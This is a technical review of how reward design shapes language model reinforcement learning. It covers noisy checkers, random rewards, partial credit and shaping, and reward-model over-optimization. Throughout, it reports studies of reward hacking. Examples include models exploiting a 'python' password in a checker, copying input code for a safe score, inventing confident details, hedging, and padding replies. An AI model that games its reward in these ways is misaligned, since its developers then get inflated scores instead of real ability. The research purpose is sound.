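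Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by adding each kind to a perfect checker for sums with decimals. Random errors at moderate rates mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers in one common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format and then improved as usual. Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted anything close to the right number, it was accepting nearly every answer by about step 50, and learning stalled.

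The worst case was a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the password was "Certainly", accuracy ended at 64.3%, because a model can say "Certainly" and still do the sum. Gupta and Joshi add that when a password worked only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it, because it brought too little advantage over honest answers. An intermittent reward can therefore be too weak to establish a habit in a network.

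These errors were planted, and natural ones can be milder. In one case from the survey, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points by training it on random rewards, even though a reward that ignores the answer has a $J$ of zero and should teach nothing. Training on correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points.

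They attribute the result to a side effect of clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before further reward has no effect. A token at 90% would have to pass 100% to reach the limit, so nothing caps its rise, while the rule still caps its fall at 72%. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, and this asymmetry leaves common tokens more common. If the model's usual way of solving problems is better than its rarer ones, accuracy improves. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

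The gain also depends heavily on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or harmed it. It attributes the gain to contamination, meaning Qwen had probably seen the benchmark's problems before. It also notes that the chat format lowered Qwen's starting score, so some of the improvement was recovery from that drop. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more broadly that random rewards can make a behaviour more usable if the model can already produce it from the prompt. In its experiments, two starting models changed by different amounts after training on identical answers and coin tosses. All of these explanations attribute the improvement to the model or the algorithm, since a coin toss contains no information about which answers are right.

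### Advice from an animal trainer

A neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years published *Alignment Fine-Tuning: Lessons from Operant Conditioning* on 17 December 2025 under the name foodforthought. The post offers six lessons as ideas to test, and some hold up better than others.

Two of them address weaknesses of policy gradient training. Trainers use a click or a beep to mark the exact moment of a correct action, and foodforthought suggests marking the point where a model's reasoning goes right or wrong. This would add information that a final score lacks, since every token normally gets the same reward. Trainers also show an animal the right response after a mistake and let it try again. A demonstration could also help when all eight answers in a group are wrong and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, although the model would then be learning from an example rather than a reward.

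The advice to vary the setting during training also seems sound, and doesn't depend on how rewards work. The case for starting alignment training very early is weaker. It rests on the high plasticity of young mammals, which foodforthought suggests evolved so that they can learn from their parents. A network has no such developmental programme, and its developer sets the learning rate, so only an experiment could show whether the effects of early training last.

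Of the findings on animals, the one about weaning them off rewards applies least well to a network. Weaning makes sense for an animal that notices when rewards become rare. In GRPO, randomly withholding rewards from correct answers only weakens the signal. The network doesn't experience scarcity, so this can't prepare it for fewer rewards later.

On extinction, foodforthought first assumed that models keep learning from users after release, then revised the post on hearing that their weights are generally fixed. Extinction can't occur in the weights without updates. But the post also describes a dog that has learned not to steal from the table and then, left alone one day, eats a whole Thanksgiving turkey. The turkey rewarded stealing; the dog's training hadn't faded for lack of reward. A policy gradient would also respond to such a reward.

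## When does partial credit help learning, and when does it stall it?

A trainer can only reward what an animal does, and many useful behaviours never happen by chance. Shaping gets around this by rewarding successive approximations, which are actions that come closer and closer to the desired one.

B. F. Skinner recalled that in 1943 he and two colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball towards toy pins with a sideways movement of its beak. They planned to give it food after the first swipe, but it never made one. They then turned to shaping, giving the pigeon food for anything that slightly resembled a swipe, perhaps only a look at the ball, and gradually becoming stricter. Within minutes the bird was hitting the ball around the box.

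Each reward in shaping is binary, but the criterion changes. Once the pigeon reliably looks at the ball, the trainer stops rewarding looks and waits for a touch. The bird has no reason to do more if the trainer keeps rewarding looks, but if the trainer raises the criterion too fast, the food stops and the behaviour extinguishes. Animals also tend to vary their behaviour when an expected reward doesn't come, and some of the new attempts go further than the old ones. GRPO doesn't increase variation in this way when every answer in a group gets no reward.

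Partial credit for language models usually follows a fixed scale. A program that passes seven of its ten tests earns 0.7 at any point in training, so approximate solutions are rewarded as much at the end as they were at the start.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra reward for progress can change which behaviour earns the most. In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

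In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a condition that rules this out. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns a bonus of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 1, the cyclist loses as much by riding away as it gained by approaching, so a full circle earns nothing. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, the potentials in between cancel and leave

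$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonus adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does along the way, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

The condition is of little use when a language model's whole response counts as one action, because every answer to a prompt then gets the same total bonus, and subtracting the group baseline removes it. Partial credit for passing unit tests does not meet the condition, since it gives different answers different amounts. It still leaves the best policy unchanged if a fully correct answer is possible, because no other answer scores as high.

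However, a reward can rank the right policy highest and still be a poor signal for learning it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers studying reward shaping mostly check whether a change in reward preserves the ranking of policies. They show that some changes slow policy gradient training even though they preserve the ranking, while some that alter the ranking speed it up.

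### What partial credit can teach

Binary reward can fail completely when success is rare. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, to name the category a word belongs to. A stronger model supplied the reference answers. One run used a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The other used a graded reward for similarity in meaning, measured by turning both answers into vectors and comparing their directions.

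Over 100,000 attempts, the binary reward stayed at zero, while the similarity reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The binary reward also stayed at or near zero on the other four tasks, including copying a sentence exactly. This shows that the model could learn from the graded signal. It doesn't show how well the model learned the task, because the two curves use different scales. A similarity of 0.5 may mean that the model often names a related category and rarely the right one.

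Ramasubramanian and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on images. Their model drew a box around an object, and its score was the box's overlap with the correct one, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They trained the model on that score with TailRL, and on two binary versions of it with MaxRL. TailRL is identical to MaxRL when a reward has only two values, so the runs differed only in how finely the reward was graded.

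| Reward in training | Images with overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, pass mark 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Binary, pass mark 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Graded | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Each binary reward taught the model to reach that reward's pass mark about as well as the graded reward did, but it didn't reward improvement beyond that mark. Sampling more boxes per image did not help, because a box that barely passes and a perfect one both earn 1. The graded reward wasn't enough by itself, though. With the same graded reward, GRPO and RLOO did worse using 1,024 boxes per image than TailRL did using 16. (All figures are approximate.)

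### Grading within pass and fail

A developer can also grade answers without letting a wrong one outscore a right one. Tao and colleagues call their method HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). A rule-based checker first divides the answers to a prompt into accepted and rejected ones. A reward model then ranks the answers within each set:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts it} \end{cases}$$

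Here $u$ is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer in the set to 1 for the highest. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

Tao and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 problems at a time and tested them on problems whose answers are hard to verify. GPT-4o judged the Qwen model's answers.

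| Model | Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Easy to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mixed | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Easy to verify | 28.7 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Hard to verify | 30.9 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Mixed | 30.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

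HERO came first in all six cases, with a lead of 2.3 to 9.2 points over the better single reward. Simply blending the two signals made training unstable, so the separation between accepted and rejected answers seems to matter. Using a reward model ten times larger did not clearly improve results.

Grading the failures helped more than grading the successes. When Tao and colleagues graded only the rejected answers, scores rose by 6.2 points on hard-to-verify problems and 2.0 on easy-to-verify ones. This makes sense because HERO can still reinforce the most promising failure when the checker rejects every answer to a prompt. The effect can be large even when $\alpha$ is small, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales a reward spread of 0.1 up to the same size as a wider one. On the hardest prompts, where every answer is rejected, the reward model alone therefore determines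 which answers are reinforced.

HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight from 0.5 to 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Removing this weight lowered the average on easy-to-verify tests from 62.0 to 60.8. Standard GRPO would cancel the weight because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, so the weight can affect training only in a version without that division.

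These results support combining the two sources, but they don't isolate the effect of grading, because the reward model also adds information about mathematics that the checker lacks.

### How a mediocre answer holds up training

A policy gradient changes an answer's logit, the score from which the model computes the answer's probability, at a rate equal to that probability times the answer's advantage. This holds exactly if no two answers share features, so that training on one doesn't directly affect another. The logit of a common answer with a small advantage can therefore rise much faster than that of a rare answer with a large advantage.

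Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible answers. The best earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and three bad ones earn −1 each. In one version, the average reward starts at zero, so each answer's advantage initially equals its reward.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Push | Push if the mediocre answer earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
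| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With partial credit, training goes wrong in three steps:

1. The mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer becomes less likely even though training is pushing its logit up.
2. As the mediocre answer takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the mediocre answer's advantage shrinks to almost nothing.
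3. The best answer still has an advantage of about 0.2, but it is now so rare that this hardly matters. If its probability has fallen to 1%, its push is only 0.002.

If the mediocre answer gets −1 instead, training reinforces only the best answer, and the policy moves straight towards it.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Let $p$ be the best answer's starting probability. Under their assumptions, which include a mediocre answer that starts out far more likely than the best one, the time needed to get close to the best reward satisfies

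$$t_{\text{partial credit}} \;\ge\; c_1\,p^{-14/13}, \qquad t_{\text{no partial credit}} \;\le\; c_2\,p^{-1},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on $p$. As $p$ shrinks, the gap between the two times grows without limit. It may grow slowly, however. If $p$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the first bound rises about 1,700-fold and the second 1,000-fold.

The proof covers a simple policy with one prompt and exact gradients, so every answer contributes to every update and the stall doesn't depend on bad luck in sampling. Low reward variance at the start doesn't explain the stall either. In the example above, the variance starts at 0.82 with partial credit and 0.19 without it. The variance with partial credit disappears later, once nearly every answer is the mediocre one. This complicates Razin and colleagues' finding that higher starting variance tends to speed up learning.

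By the same reasoning, a reward model that scores mediocre answers too low may help training. The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair of answers as an error. Shang and colleagues tried a version that doesn't count the error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since training won't reinforce that answer. Across 13 reward models, the new measure usually predicted the language model's improvement better than the old one. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

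### Half credit for half the task

Shang and colleagues then tested partial credit on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same pair of constraints to each. One pair they tested required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word. In one run, the model received 0.5 for each constraint it met. In the other, it received 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. Both runs used GRPO with 96 responses per prompt.

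If the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, half credit could teach it only the easier one. Binary reward taught it both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. If the model initially met both constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

Some simple arithmetic shows why half credit favours the easier constraint. Suppose the model meets one constraint 60% of the time and the other 2% of the time, independently. In large groups, GRPO raises the log-odds of meeting each one at these relative rates:

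| Reward | Easier constraint | Harder constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each constraint | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 1 for both, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Half credit pushes the easier constraint about 12 times as hard as the harder one. Binary reward pushes the harder one more, because responses that fail it earn nothing for meeting the easier one. But if the constraints really were independent, half credit would only delay learning the harder one. Once the model always met the easier constraint, nearly all the remaining differences in reward would come from the harder one. A lasting stall suggests that the model met the easier constraint in a way that made it less likely to meet the harder one.

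Learning with partial credit doesn't always stall when a model starts out meeting one constraint much more often than the other. Shang and colleagues give two counterexamples with the same model. One pair of constraints required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required a verb at the start and the multiples of seven between 10 and 50. Half credit quickly taught the model both constraints in each pair. Binary reward also taught both constraints in one pair but failed in the other. It often failed when the model almost never met both constraints at the start.

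### Copying the input

Ramasubramanian and colleagues give the clearest example of stalled learning on a practical task. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to make slow C++ programs faster. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed-up, so a program that ran twice as fast scored 2. Copying the input unchanged was a safe way to score 1.

Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster than the original program, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With both GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the original. More than 98% of its programs became correct, but its average reward settled just below 1. On new problems, even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original.

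With the same reward and training budget, TailRL ended at an average of 2.92. On new problems, the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. TailRL gives extra credit for speeds that few other attempts reach, which offsets the early advantage of copying.

The reward here measured exactly what the developers wanted, so the stall came from how GRPO and RLOO used it. A binary reward for beating the original speed would have given copying no reward. But if every program had the same 2.1% chance of success, about 70% of groups of 16 would have had no successes to learn from.

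### The starting chance of full success

A model can learn from binary reward only if some of its sampled responses succeed. If it succeeds one time in 10,000, a group of 96 responses to one prompt, the number used in the two-constraint experiment, contains a success only about 1% of the time. Partial credit is most useful when success is this rare.

Partial credit does not guarantee learning when full success is rare. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small model to find the shortest path through a maze. Half of the reward was for ending near the goal, and the other half was for reaching it by a short route. A path that stopped just short of the goal earned almost 0.5, and one that reached it by a route twice as long as necessary earned 0.75. When the model initially found a shortest path only about once in 10,000 attempts, GRPO and RLOO did not reliably improve its success rate,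 but TailRL did. When the starting rate was high enough, the model learned well with all three methods.

One remedy is to change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues with a model that almost never produced a fully correct answer. Training it first on partial credit and then on binary reward worked better than using binary reward from the start. The switch resembles the rising criterion in shaping, since partial credit makes full success common enough to reward, and binary reward then reinforces only full success.

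### The likeness between partial and full solutions

In a neural network, training on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. Shang and colleagues extended their theory to cover this by giving each answer a list of features. If the mediocre and best answers have similar features, making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too, so the mediocre answer need not cause a stall. If their features are very similar, the model may even need partial credit to reach the best answer. If their features point in opposite directions, training towards the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely, so the stall lasts longer and training may never reach the best answer.

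This may explain why partial credit worked better for boxes than for programs. A model can turn a box with an overlap of 0.6 into one with 0.9 by moving its edges slightly. A model that always copies programs gets no practice at rewriting them and no longer tries the risky changes that could make them faster. In the opening example, the median function that fails on even-length lists needs only one small correction. A program that passes tests by returning a memorised value would be a much worse starting point, even with the same score.

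### Whether the scale tracks the goal

Partial credit can also reward the wrong kind of progress. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared binary, graded and hybrid rewards on school-level arithmetic problems. The graded reward gave credit for a number close to the right one, for text to which the model assigned high probability, for signs of reasoning such as step words and mathematical symbols, and for agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The binary reward gave 1 for the right answer, plus a small bonus for the required format. Two hybrid schedules moved gradually from one reward to the other between training steps 50 and 150.

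| Reward | Accuracy | Average reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40% | 0.29 |
| Graded | 28% | 0.59 |
| Graded, then binary | 33% | 0.59 |
| Binary, then graded | 33% | 0.59 |

The graded reward was about twice as high on average as the binary reward, but the model trained on it solved fewer problems. It quickly improved on the easy measures, such as the likelihood of its text, while its answers improved little. Being close to the right number is also a poor sign of progress in arithmetic, where a sound method with one slip can give an answer that is far off. Sahoo recommends the hybrid rewards for speed and stability, but both produced less accurate models than binary reward did. The evidence is weak because each reward had only one run of 200 steps, and a test of 100 problems has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

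In Plashchinsky's task of rewriting positive sentences as negative ones, the similarity reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the model's outputs lost nearly all their variety. The model may have learned a stock way of sounding negative that earned moderate credit for almost any sentence.

Binary reward can also fail to track the goal. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about the next word of a text. If a text describes a woman who sees patients all day in a hospital and then continues "Mary is a nurse", an exact-match reward gives "doctor" 0, the same as "banana", even though "doctor" also fits. In BOW, the model instead describes which words would fit, and a second model reads only that description. The reward is the probability the second model gives to the actual next word, so a description that narrows the options earns partial credit.

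In experiments by Shen and colleagues, exact-match training lowered both models' scores on all ten reasoning benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 58.5 to 46.2. When trained with the graded reward, it scored 58.2 and matched or beat the original model on seven of the ten benchmarks. The grading may account for only part of the difference, because the model was also trained to give a single word under exact match and a description of the possibilities under the graded reward.

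## Why do models exploit small differences in a learned score?

A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, even when they are equally good. One scores slightly higher, perhaps because it is longer or has a bulleted list. Thousands of updates in favour of such answers can turn a slight bias in the reward model into a strong tendency in the policy. This can lead to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving or started to get worse.

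### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They trained a language model using one proxy's score as the reward and tracked both that score and the gold reward.

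The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With a larger reward model, $b$ was smaller, so the peak came later and was higher. The gold reward also rose and fell without any training, when Gao and colleagues simply picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of a growing number of samples.

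More preference data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same distance from their starting points. Like early stopping, a KL penalty kept the policy from going as far past the peak, but it didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

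### How a useful score comes to favour a bad answer

Random noise can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

points of true quality. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent progress is real. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality keeps rising with it. An equal error on every answer does no harm at all, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. For quality to fall, the errors must favour particular kinds of answers.

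A small example shows how this happens. Its starting probabilities and qualities come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), and its rewards are made up.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

On the model's initial answers, this reward has a correlation of 0.67 with quality. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the result of long training, with stronger optimization at smaller coefficients:

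| KL coefficient | Average reward | Average quality | Share of trick answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.61 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 94% |

Mild optimization mostly replaces fair answers with good ones, but stronger optimization replaces both with answers that use a trick the reward model scores too highly. Testing the reward model on the original policy's answers would have shown it to be fairly accurate, because the trick is rare until training makes it common.

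### Measurements from 2026

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. After 600 steps, 41–66% of the gain in the proxy reward had no matching gain in the gold reward. In one run, this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

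The policies also learned different habits from the two reward models, even though both models ranked unseen pairs of answers equally accurately (79.8%). Wang and colleagues asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
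| Qwen | Before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to specific details stated confidently. The Llama one favoured displays of diligence, such as an explanation of how to look the answer up. Training therefore amplified the errors that a reward model favoured, but it hardly changed the policies' habit of repeating a user's mistaken suggestion, which neither reward model consistently scored higher or lower.

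Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three series of published models. Heavy formatting became more common in all three during preference training, then stayed level in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

Quality doesn't always rise before it falls. In a legal-reasoning run described in *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the training reward rose. By the end of training, the model's answers had more citations and legal jargon. The problem isn't limited to learned scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward for good-looking behaviour reached about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the length limit didn't help, and the account attributes the problem to the shape of the reward.

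One common remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows mathematically that retraining can also make the problem worse, because a policy's exploitative answers can shift the retrained reward model so that it overrates them even more. In the paper's small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

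Wang and colleagues audited a random share of answers, replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward and penalizing the policy for answers the proxy had overrated. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones with the same expected penalty. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the policy's win rate by about 4 points.

### Good above bad, but equals apart

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, link reward hacking to the fineness of the score. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". These are some of the scores from Skywork V1, a popular reward model:

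| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles together, but their scores differ by 6.5 points. A policy trained on these scores would learn to name Djokovic, even though naming any of the other champions would be equally correct.

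The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks the better of two answers higher, which says nothing about ties. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use two measures, both with a tolerance $\epsilon$ below which a difference doesn't count:

$$\text{Discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \,\big|\, a \text{ is better than } b\big)$$

$$\text{Specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \,\big|\, a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big)$$

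With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 scores 83% on discriminative ability and 25% on specificity for the Wimbledon prompt.

A reward model can score every better answer above every worse one (perfect discriminative ability) and still give different scores to equally good answers (no specificity). Suppose quality comes in whole levels, each level is worth 10 points, and the reward model's error is always less than 5 points. Level-one answers then score between 5 and 15, and level-two answers between 15 and 25, so the two levels never overlap. But two level-two answers might score 16 and 24, even though they are equally good.

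Ignoring score gaps smaller than a threshold $\epsilon$ raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range and $\epsilon$ is expressed as a fraction of one level, specificity is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$ and discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is $1 - \epsilon^2/2$.

| Treatment of the score | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
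|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tolerance of a third of a level | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| Tolerance of two thirds | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Tolerance of a full level | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Cut-off midway between two levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No tolerance brings the average above 83%, but a well-placed cut-off reaches 100% on both measures. The proof assumes that there are only two levels of quality and that errors are too small to change the ranking. Skywork V1 violates the second assumption on the Wimbledon prompt because it ranks Sock above Farah.

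The argument also qualifies Razin and colleagues' finding that higher reward variance speeds up learning. The variance is useful when it separates good answers from bad ones, but when the answers are equally good, the policy learns the reward model's quirks. GRPO can enlarge even tiny gaps between such answers because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

A learned score can depend on an answer's wording as well as its meaning. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities instead of a separate scoring layer. Raising such a reward for one answer can lower it for another that means the same thing in different words.

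### Grouping answers that are about equally good

Nobody knows where the levels lie for a real prompt, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's uncertainty:

1. They score each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units. This technique is called dropout, and the spread of the four scores gives an uncertainty $\sigma_i$ around the answer's score $\mu_i$.
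2. For each pair of answers, they calculate the probability that the two scores really differ by less than a chosen margin $\Delta$:

$$P\big(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

3. They form groups in which every pair exceeds a set probability, such as 80%.
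4. They rank the groups by average score and use the rank as the reward.

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reward is still graded but has only one value per group. The method needs no new reward model, but it made training about 15% slower.

The method can't correct a wrong ranking, however. For Skywork V1, the margin was 10 points. If the Wimbledon scores above were exact, the method would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the top group and group Cabal and Farah with the two wrong answers.

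Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on benchmark prompts with several acceptable answers. Grouping raised specificity for all four but somewhat reduced discriminative ability. For GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79% and discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. The changes were smaller for Skywork V1, from 42% to 53% and from 99% to 97%. Splitting the answers into pass and fail at the median score reduced discriminative ability more, to 66–68%. A binary reward therefore loses a lot of information if its cut-off doesn't match a real difference in quality.

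### Hedging words

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether grouping reduces reward hacking by training reward models on deliberately biased preferences. Most of the preferences favoured answers that followed instructions correctly. The other 10% or 20% compared equally correct answers and favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting scores.

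With 20% spurious preferences, the policy trained on raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. At step 32 it answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" throughout. The policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept following instructions well. Training on raw scores did some damage even with 10% spurious preferences.

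This problem occurred naturally in ChatGPT's training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for the "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the signal and filtered its training data, but that GPT-5.5 was already in training by then.

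### Twenty-four comparisons

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on raw and grouped scores from the four existing reward models. They used two strengths of KL penalty and tested the trained models on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems, for 24 comparisons. Grouped scores beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as unchanged.

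Some results described as "unchanged" differ considerably, since each averages only three runs. In one comparison with Skywork V2, the mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4, with a standard deviation of 28.3, because one of the three runs began answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Grouping helped most where raw scores had done the most harm. With the ArmoRM reward model and the stronger penalty, the mathematics score was 20.8 after training on raw scores and 45.1 after training on grouped ones. The untrained model had scored 47.2, so in that case grouping prevented most of the decline but did not improve mathematics performance.

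All of these runs used the same base model and the same algorithm, GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues add that discrete rewards could slow learning and so lower a model's peak ability. When all the answers in a group fall into one cluster, GRPO has nothing to learn from, even if some are slightly better.

### The same reward model, with and without grading

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared binary and continuous rewards from the same reward model while training a chatbot to respond with more empathy. The reward model, WorldPM, estimated the probability that a reply was better than a fixed reference reply. One run used that probability as the reward, and another used only whether the reply won or lost. The binary run performed better, and its reward hacking began later than in the continuous run.

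The model being trained hacked the score by producing longer and longer replies. The better replies in the preference data were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to reward length itself. When Zhang and colleagues used its raw score without a reference reply, hacking began after about 3,000 samples. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed the hacking to about 4,000 samples but did not prevent it.

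They also trained a generative reward model that reasons before choosing between the reply and the reference, and saw no such collapse. WorldPM had been slightly more accurate on unseen comparisons, so accuracy didn't predict which model would avoid collapse. The generative model's reward was also binary, which may partly explain its stability.

### Checking facts with and without partial credit

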